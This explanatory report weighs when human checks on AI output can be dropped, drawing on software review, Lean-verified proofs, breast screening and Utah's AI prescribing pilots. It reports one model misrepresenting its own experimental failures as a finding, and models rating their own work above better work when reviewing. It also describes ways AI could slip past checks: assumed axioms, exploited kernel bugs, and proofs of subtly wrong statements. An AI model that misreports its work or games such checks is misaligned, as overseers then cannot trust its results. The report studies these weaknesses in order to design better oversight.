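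Some users still approve certain kinds of work by hand. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies for *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website. Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding, but he checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' pull requests before they go out. Chad Kunsman of Gusto approves each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three require human approval where a mistake could affect others or be hard to undo. However, they are satisfied customers in a vendor's article, which gives no defect or outage rates.

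The classifier checks whether an action is safe and authorised, not whether the finished code is correct. One Adobe team uses auto mode to build and check pricing pages, and its engineers then review the finished pull requests. Nuro's research agents work overnight and leave pull requests for people to review in the morning. Both companies have dropped human approval of each action but kept a final human check.

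### Developers who no longer read code

Some developers have stopped reading the finished code too. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) writes that stopping isn't safe, but that he made it a rule anyway because agents write code faster than he can read it. He uses fixed rules to block common faults in AI-written code, such as duplication and tests that don't test anything. Several models then review each change. One sees only the change, another the whole codebase and a third only the specification. Agents fix what the reviewers find and submit the code for review again.

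Martin gives the reviewers different information so that they share fewer blind spots, but reports no measurements of whether this works. He also accepts that they can all agree on the wrong thing if the specification is wrong, so he writes the requirements himself. He then runs the finished program as a customer would. For a service that reports live American football scores, he would check that the scores match the game and that answers arrive within 200 milliseconds.

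Running the program before release still counts as a final human check. Martin now tests what the program does instead of reading its code. He may well notice a wrong score, but he is unlikely to notice a security hole that never shows up in normal use.

Bronsdon gives up more, because his lead model usually decides when code is ready. He makes an exception for critical infrastructure and code that could endanger lives. He has some commercial interest in the subject. A sponsor of his newsletter sells memory for AI agents, and he discloses that he has consulted for one of the suppliers he uses.

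In *Agentic Verification*, Osmani (2026) argues that a person is still responsible for what ships, but should review evidence that the software works instead of reading every line of code. He puts most weight on end-to-end tests, which imitate a real user who signs up, puts an item in the cart, pays and sees a confirmation. A test of one small part can pass even when the feature is broken, because the agent may have written both the code and the test from the same misunderstanding of the feature. Osmani thinks an end-to-end test is much less likely to pass when the feature is broken.

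He also recommends property tests, in which someone states a rule that must always hold and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs that might break it. One common rule is that doing something twice must have the same effect as doing it once. If the shop applied this rule to refunds, the tool could find the double refund even if nobody had thought about customers who click twice. Someone still has to know that the rule applies to refunds, which is part of setting the specification.

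According to Osmani, how much review a change needs depends on how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will be in use and how many people have to understand it. A developer with no users can rely heavily on tests, while a team maintaining a ten-year-old application also uses review to spread knowledge of how the system works. Martin acknowledges that review was how people learned the codebase and kept track of what their colleagues were building, and he says teams will have to find another way to do this.

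Martin, Bronsdon and Osmani all leave it to people to decide what the software should do. Osmani and Martin also leave it to a person who has seen the software work to decide whether it is ready, while Bronsdon usually leaves that decision to a model.

### Incidents and defects

The best evidence would compare how often software fails with and without human review. The closest available figures come from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work and tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Osmani reports that teams that moved from low to high use of AI had 242.7% more incidents per pull request, or about 3.4 times as many. They also merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review. Osmani says nobody had decided to stop reviewing, but reviewers couldn't keep up. Teams with disciplined engineering practices fared no better than other teams.

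The missing reviews probably explain only a small part of the extra incidents. Suppose a team used to merge 10 of every 100 changes without review and had one incident per 100 changes. After the increases, it would merge about 13 without review and have 3.4 incidents. If the missing reviews were the only cause, the three additional unreviewed changes would have to account for all 2.4 additional incidents.

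Another likely cause is that the code itself has more faults. CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI help as in those written only by people. CodeRabbit and Faros both sell products that such findings help to promote, as Osmani points out. Faros also compared teams by how much they used AI, not by whether people reviewed the code.

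Figures on output don't settle the matter either. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies ship about 25% more pull requests, but not how many of these later caused problems. GitClear, another company that measures programmers' work, found that people who use AI daily produce about four times as much code as people who don't, but that the daily users' own productivity had risen by only about 12% from a year earlier.

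Even good incident records would be hard to interpret, because companies choose where to remove human review. Suppose the shop stops reviewing changes to its help pages, where 0.1% of changes cause an incident, and keeps reviewing changes to payments, where 2% do. Reviewed changes would then have 20 times the incident rate of unreviewed ones, even if review prevented half of all payment incidents. Conversely, if a company skips review when it is in a hurry, its unreviewed changes may fail more often because the work was rushed.

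Some errors also go unnoticed for a long time. Customers who receive a refund twice may not complain, so the shop might not notice until it reconciles its accounts. A security hole can go undetected until somebody exploits it. A company that stopped reading code in the summer of 2026 would have seen only some of the consequences by December.

Random assignment would solve the selection problem. A company could send every change through its AI checks, have people review a random half of the accepted changes, and track both halves for a year. If 1% of reviewed changes and 1.5% of unreviewed ones caused incidents, the company would need about 7,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large company could manage that many, but a small team would struggle.

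### What people rejected after the tests had passed

A quicker method is to ask people whether they would accept work that has passed an automated check. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent tries to fix each problem, and an automated grader tests the result.

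METR hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years ago. They didn't know whether an AI or a person had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

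Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have accepted only about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Without it, they accepted between a third and a half. The tests rarely rejected a valid fix. Maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one of those problems.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the tests' false-accept rate. The five models made 475 attempts at the study's problems, and 265 passed the tests. If half of the passing attempts were unacceptable, along with nearly all of the 210 that failed, the tests accepted about 39% of the unacceptable changes. This estimate counts working changes with poor style as unacceptable, so the rate for changes that don't work would be lower.

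The maintainers rejected changes that had passed for three main reasons. Some didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own, some fixed the problem but broke something else, and the rest worked but were too long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder reported that many of the rejections were due to functional errors, not style. The tests covered only the behaviour their writers had thought to check, while a maintainer could ask whether the change solved the user's problem and fitted the rest of the code.

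Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes shifted as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without solving the problem. A company that looked only at the test results would have missed these new functional errors. With Claude Opus 4, poor code quality was the only fault in more of the faulty changes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. METR also found some evidence that test scores rose faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

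The study measures what a person adds after one layer of tests. A chain of AI reviewers, which the study did not include, might have caught some of the same faults. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the people who wrote the original changes could usually revise them. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025, may also do better.

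The maintainers were inconsistent reviewers as well. They rejected about a third of the human changes, all of which their own projects had once accepted. Many of these rejections seem to have been over details, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. When METR counted every change that reached 80% as a pass, the gap between the tests and the maintainers stayed about the same, so the maintainers' pickiness about details doesn't explain it.

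### Work graded against an employer's standard

Programming has tests that can catch at least some errors, but much other office work doesn't, so a person's judgement is often the only standard. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work, which includes programming, design and research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics, building data tools and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt without human help.

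The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that, on every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work such as data analysis than on work that needed judgement. For instance, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

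One of GPT-6 Astra's errors shows what an automated check could miss. It ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A check of the code or the arithmetic could have passed, because the program had run and the 22% was an accurate count. To catch the error, a reviewer had to ask why so many answers were missing.

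Epoch now partly automates one job, making basic charts. It dropped this task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones. None met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are nearly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hong also found that the models tended to stick with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

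The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference may approve its own work in review when it should ask for changes. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites other studies in which models rated their own writing and judgements above those of other models. In some of these studies, the bias remained after the researchers accounted for quality. The bias may arise because models prefer text that seems familiar, which would include their own.

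More capable models may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater ability didn't reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse.

Using another company's model as the reviewer helps only if the lead model judges the reviewer's objections fairly. Bronsdon has GPT-6.1 Sol review code from Opus 5.5, but his lead model is usually also Opus 5.5. If it favours code from its own model family, it could dismiss a valid objection. He could reduce that risk by using a third company's model as the lead, or by having the reviewer write a test that fails if the bug is real.

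## Mathematics: proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics is the strongest case for doing without a human reader. Epoch's staff had to judge whether a chart was readable and whether a finding mattered. Checking whether a mathematical proof is valid takes far less judgement, because each step either follows from the axioms by the rules of logic or it doesn't. A computer can check every step, and mathematicians now accept AI-written proofs that nobody has read from beginning to end.

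### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. Its files contain definitions, theorem statements and proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, a shared library that authors can build on.

Every proof has to pass the kernel, a small program that checks each step against fixed rules. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can write the numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n). The kernel checks that the library contains the rule behind that last step, and that applying it to 2m + 2n gives 2(m + n). If the author writes 2mn instead of 2(m + n), the kernel rejects the proof.

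Other parts of Lean fill in routine steps, and an AI can write the rest. Neither has to be reliable, because the kernel checks the finished proof. A model that reviews a prose proof may find a wrong argument plausible for the same reason as the model that wrote it. The kernel doesn't assess plausibility, so it doesn't make that error. It also checks the last of a million steps exactly as it checks the first, which suits long tasks where one error invalidates the result.

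AI has made such proofs much faster to write. According to Hales, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took people about 20 work-years to write and has about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. Reading the Lean at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take almost 12 years.

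The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their answers to four questions.

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
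| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the statements |
| Is the proof valid? | Several kernels accepted it |

Only the question about the statement called for mathematical judgement.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the author's assumptions, but those assumptions need a separate check. Lean lets an author add an axiom or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so an AI could "prove" anything by assuming it. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a missing proof shows up in that list. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found only Lean's three standard axioms. One makes statements that imply each other equal, another is a version of the axiom of choice, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as identical.

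The communities ran the kernels on a plain data export of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines couldn't interfere. On Sutherland's computers, a kernel called nanoda accepted the export after 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, after just over three minutes. Two checkers gave no verdict at first, though neither rejected the proof. An older version of con-leche didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, and the checker lean4lean reached its step limit on five files. Both accepted the proof once Sutherland used a newer con-leche and raised lean4lean's limit.

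On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof that was about 76,000 lines long and also written with Claude. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran this version through six kernels himself, and all of them accepted it. He reports his checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks, so a model from the family that found the proof also operated the tools. That would be a reason for doubt with an AI reviewer, but it matters less here because both men published what anyone with a large enough computer needs to repeat the checks without Claude.

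### When a kernel is wrong

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it only because of a bug. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof also passed a week-old version of another checker, nanoda, which had a different bug. Even mechanical checks can have correlated errors when one checker's code is based on another's. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it followed the official code for that part.

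Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean's kernel does too much. Paulson helped create Isabelle, a rival system that builds many of the same features outside its kernel, where they can't cause contradictions. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is evidence that a separately written kernel helps, but it comes from a deliberate search for bugs, not from wrong proofs that people had submitted in earnest.

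Lean's developers fixed the bugs and added kernels that come with a proof of their own correctness. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, and proved that it can't accept a false theorem (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which makes the verification somewhat circular. A bug in the compiler could also make con-leche misbehave, so the developers made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language.

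Lean's logical rules are a smaller worry. They are free of contradictions if and only if standard set theory, with added axioms about very large infinite sets, is too. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) credits this result to earlier work and proves a closer connection between the two systems.

Aksu argued that a sound proof checker stays effective even against a generator that searches for its weaknesses. The Collatz episode shows how much this depends on the checker being sound. However, in *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. If several current kernels check the same proof, an agent would have to fool all of them at once to get a false proof accepted.

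### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

A kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Suppose someone asks an AI to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The AI leaves out "only" and "above 1", so its definition fits every positive whole number.

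Every whole number fits that definition. To write 10 as a sum of two "primes", the AI can use 1 + 9, and the same method works for every other even number. The proof takes a few lines and uses no extra axioms. The theorem's name and wording look right, because the mistake is in a definition that may be in another file. Adding kernels wouldn't help, since every kernel would correctly accept the proof as valid.

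Some wrong statements are easy to catch because nobody can prove them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The dangerous mistakes make a theorem easier to prove, as in the Goldbach example.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the danger was small. Mathlib's statement fits on one line, and in ordinary notation it says that for every complex number s,

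$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\ldots\},\quad s\neq 1\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months before anyone had a proof, so Loeffler and Stoll couldn't have adjusted it to suit one. Sutherland's file with this statement and four related ones contains about 52,000 definitions and supporting results, compared with almost 1.5 million in the full proof. Those 52,000 all come from Mathlib, where people have reviewed them, and an error in a basic definition would probably have caused problems in other theorems.

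People therefore did their essential work before the proof existed, by setting the specification. Programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib. Nobody had to read the finished proof as a final check.

### When AI also writes the statement

The best case is a short statement that experts have already vetted, but some formal statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. According to Xena's post, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence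 that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it, since many possible mistakes in the definitions would have made it false. That evidence is weak when a mistake could make the theorem easier to prove, as the Goldbach example shows.

People can also misread what a proof covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved every main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

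A Lean proof can also fail to match the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found this mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but the check doesn't show whether the written argument works. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a program that always translates correctly, but an expert can still check a particular statement.

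Even when a formal statement is faithful to a problem's wording, a kernel can't check whether that wording captures what mathematicians wanted to know. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI's result seemed to qualify for a million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole.

Another model could compare a formal statement with its English version. This would again rely on a model's judgement, with the blind spots that earlier experiments found, but the model would have much less to read than if it checked the whole proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. It recommends writing the statement separately, in a trusted environment, and having a program confirm that the submitted proof matches it. It lists a mistake in the trusted statement among the things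 that can still go wrong.

This is one reason to be careful about how fast AI adds to the libraries. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. If new definitions arrive faster than experts can vet them, the statements will become the bottleneck, as proofs once were.

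### Understanding a proof nobody has read

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and they were certain of the Riemann hypothesis before they could explain it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 265-page draft of November 22 reduces the hypothesis to 13 assumptions that it doesn't prove outright, relying on the Lean code for the rest.

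STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now makes it a separate requirement that authors understand their papers. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC 2027 committee says that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that such authors might be unable to answer basic questions at the conference. Authors must now put their names on their submissions, which are public, and each may submit at most five. They may use AI, but every listed author must be human and responsible for the work.

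Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The video can't correct an error or supply a missing proof, so it is more a test of the author's understanding than of the theorem. An author could also rehearse an explanation without understanding it well, and reviewers can't ask questions during a recorded talk.

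This check takes time too. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching every video once would take roughly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members.

### How far the case extends

The argument for trusting a kernel applies to any work with a complete formal specification, including some software. Con-leche is an example because its central requirement, that it must never accept a proof of a false theorem, is precise. For the shop, someone could specify that the total refunds on an order must never exceed what the customer paid. A proof of this would cover every possible sequence of clicks, not just the cases a test suite runs.

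But a program that never refunds anyone would satisfy that rule. The shop would have to add that customers with a valid claim get their money, and then define a valid claim, including, for example, whether a late delivery counts. Once the shop has done that, a kernel can check that the code follows the rules, but it can't supply the definition.

A complete specification for a large application might be so long that checking it would be as hard as reviewing the code. For other work, nobody has a formal definition of what counts as good, such as a readable chart or a promising research plan, the kinds of work on which Epoch and Baig et al. tested models. A kernel could check a calculation in a research plan, but someone would still have to judge whether the plan was worth carrying out.

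## Medicine and law: removing human sign-off in stages

No proof checker can determine whether a mammogram shows cancer, but cancers that screening misses often come to light within a few years, so researchers can count the misses and compare methods of checking. This has allowed medicine to run a large randomised trial of removing a human check, which software lacks. In medicine, one AI usually replaces one person, with no chain of models. The results are therefore evidence on whether a human check can be removed, but they don't measure what extra AI layers add.

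### One radiologist instead of two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could take over part of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to AI-supported screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, so a person still read every scan.

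The radiologists did 44% less reading. The average number of readings per woman fell from two to about 1.1, so roughly one mammogram in eight still had two readers. The table combines these workload figures with the final results from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and the detection rates in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

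| | Two radiologists | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The advantage in cancers found was not clear at first. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the detection rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not declined.

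Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, are the closest thing to a count of errors that got past the whole process. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support may have prevented about a third of interval cancers or added almost a fifth. This barely meets the trial's standard, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. If the two groups had had equal numbers of interval cancers, the upper limit would have been about 1.34 and the trial would have missed its standard. Because misses are this rare, even a trial of 106,000 women is barely large enough to compare two checks.

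AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is optimistic about this, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes.

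MASAI is good evidence that AI can replace the second radiologist on most scans. The remaining radiologist is then the only protection against a cancer that the software scores as low-risk. That protection may be weaker than it looks, because the radiologists could see the software's marks while they worked and could defer to it.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided that problem by adding AI instead of removing a person. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that three readers did better than the usual two. This design keeps the judgements separate, but it doesn't save any reading time.

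### Images that no radiologist reads

Regulators have already allowed AI to read some medical images alone. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its result determines whether a patient is referred to a specialist, and no clinician has to interpret the image. In the trial behind the authorisation, it detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which writes the final report on chest X-rays it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists.

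Both systems escalate suspicious cases, so the errors that no person sees are false accepts. IDx-DR clears 13% of patients who have the disease. Many people with diabetes don't have regular eye examinations, so their alternative may be no check at all. A patient whom the system wrongly clears can also be tested again a year later, when the disease may be easier to detect.

In mammography, the same step would mean that no radiologist reads the low-risk scans. Whether that is sensible depends on how many cancers a radiologist would have found in them. Suppose, for illustration, that software scores 60,000 scans as low-risk and that 12 of them, or one in 5,000, show a cancer that an alert expert could see. If radiologists missed 30% of these, the rate Evans and colleagues found when they added cancers to a normal workload, they would find about eight. Each cancer found would take around 7,000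 readings, compared with about 400 in MASAI's double-reading group. A health service might find more cancers by spending that time on high-risk scans. But before making that choice, it needs to measure how many cancers radiologists find in the low-risk group, which it can do only while they are still reading those scans.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing AI that can prescribe without a person's approval. On October 5, 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the AI produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. It can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin. KSL's *Utah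 pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that patients have weekly check-ins, and that a clinician takes over if the treatment isn't working.

Human review decreases in three stages. ABC News, citing a company post, reports that two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case involving a side effect or that the AI passed to a person. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a slightly different account, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

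Only the first stage has a final human check in the strict sense. In the second, a physician still sees every decision but can't stop it from taking effect. The late review matters less for an acne cream than for most drugs, because a patient who has used the wrong one for a few days can usually just stop. The company says the first stage will last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third can't begin before December 28, 2026.

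To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. These are weak tests with so few patients. A system whose true agreement rate was 93% would have about a 29% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. If none of 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and with 500 patients it could be as high as 0.6%. As further evidence, Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, and its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

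Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. If the physician and the AI both mistake another skin condition for acne, the case counts as a success. But two good dermatologists may choose different creams for the same patient, so some disagreements aren't errors.

Utah's pilots for refilling existing prescriptions follow the same pattern. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a physician to review Legion Health's first 250 requests before refills are issued, and the physician and the AI must agree on more than 98% of them. A physician then reviews the next 1,000 after the refills are issued, with required agreement above 99%, before monthly random sampling begins. These thresholds are higher than Nolla's, although Nolla's AI starts new treatments. One reason may be that a refill is closer to a yes-or-no question. The possible harm is also greater, since Legion's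 AI has to screen for signs of suicidal thoughts and mania.

Another company, Doctronic, began with refills of common medications. Fortune (2026) reported that a doctor would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category and 10% of cases after that. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that licensed practitioners were still authorising every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and where the AI and clinicians had disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. In general, a staged pilot can't save much of a physician's time while the physician still approves every request, and errors become harder to see once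 that approval stops.

### What a sample can miss

Suppose the acne AI makes a particular harmful error in one of every 1,000 prescriptions. If a physician checks n prescriptions at random and always recognises the error, the chance of finding no example of it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^n$$

A physician who checks 50 prescriptions a week has a 95% chance of finishing the week without seeing the error. The table shows how slowly this improves. If the third stage began on the earliest possible date, about 40 weeks of the pilot would remain.

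| Sampling plan | Prescriptions checked | Chance of never finding the error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in one week | 50 | 95% |
| 50 a month for nine months | 450 | 64% |
| 50 a week for 14 weeks | 700 | 50% |
| 50 a week for 40 weeks | 2,000 | 14% |
| 50 a week for 60 weeks | 3,000 | 5% |

The difference between the two published accounts therefore matters. If Nolla issued 500 prescriptions a month, a 10% monthly sample would correspond to the second row of the table, and the physician would more likely than not finish the pilot without seeing the error. About four or five patients would have received a harmful prescription by then. With a weekly sample of 50, the physician would probably see at least one example.

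These figures assume the physician always recognises the error when it appears in a sample. If the physician recognises it only half the time, the chance of missing it in all 40 weekly samples rises from 14% to 37%. One example is also not enough to tell how common the error is, or whether it was a one-off.

Random samples are much better at detecting a sudden deterioration. If a model update caused errors in one out of 20 prescriptions, a single sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one. For rare errors, Nolla's side-effect reviews and weekly check-ins are probably more useful than the sample, because they send a case to a clinician when something goes wrong for the patient, whether or not the AI doubts its own answer. They still miss harm that takes longer to appear or that the patient doesn't notice.

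### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

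Article 14 requires that somebody has the power to stop the system, but it does not generally require a final human check, in which a person approves each output before it takes effect. The oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. A person who monitors the system and can intervene might therefore satisfy the article, even if most outputs take effect without anyone reading them.

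The exception is remote biometric identification, which includes picking a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checking matters, given that Westbrook and colleagues found no benefit from a second nurse whom the first had primed. The two-person requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can do serious harm.

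The Act originally applied these duties to the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring, from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules from August 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. Organisations therefore have little experience of how regulators judge whether oversight is effective.

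### Signing for decisions that nobody read

A human signature can serve a purpose even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. When a physician signs a prescription, a patient who is harmed knows whom to question or sue, and the state knows whose licence to examine. The risk of losing that licence gives the physician a reason to be careful. An AI has no licence to lose and can't pay compensation. By this argument, removing the sign-off would be wrong even if the AI made fewer mistakes than the physician, unless someone else took on the responsibility.

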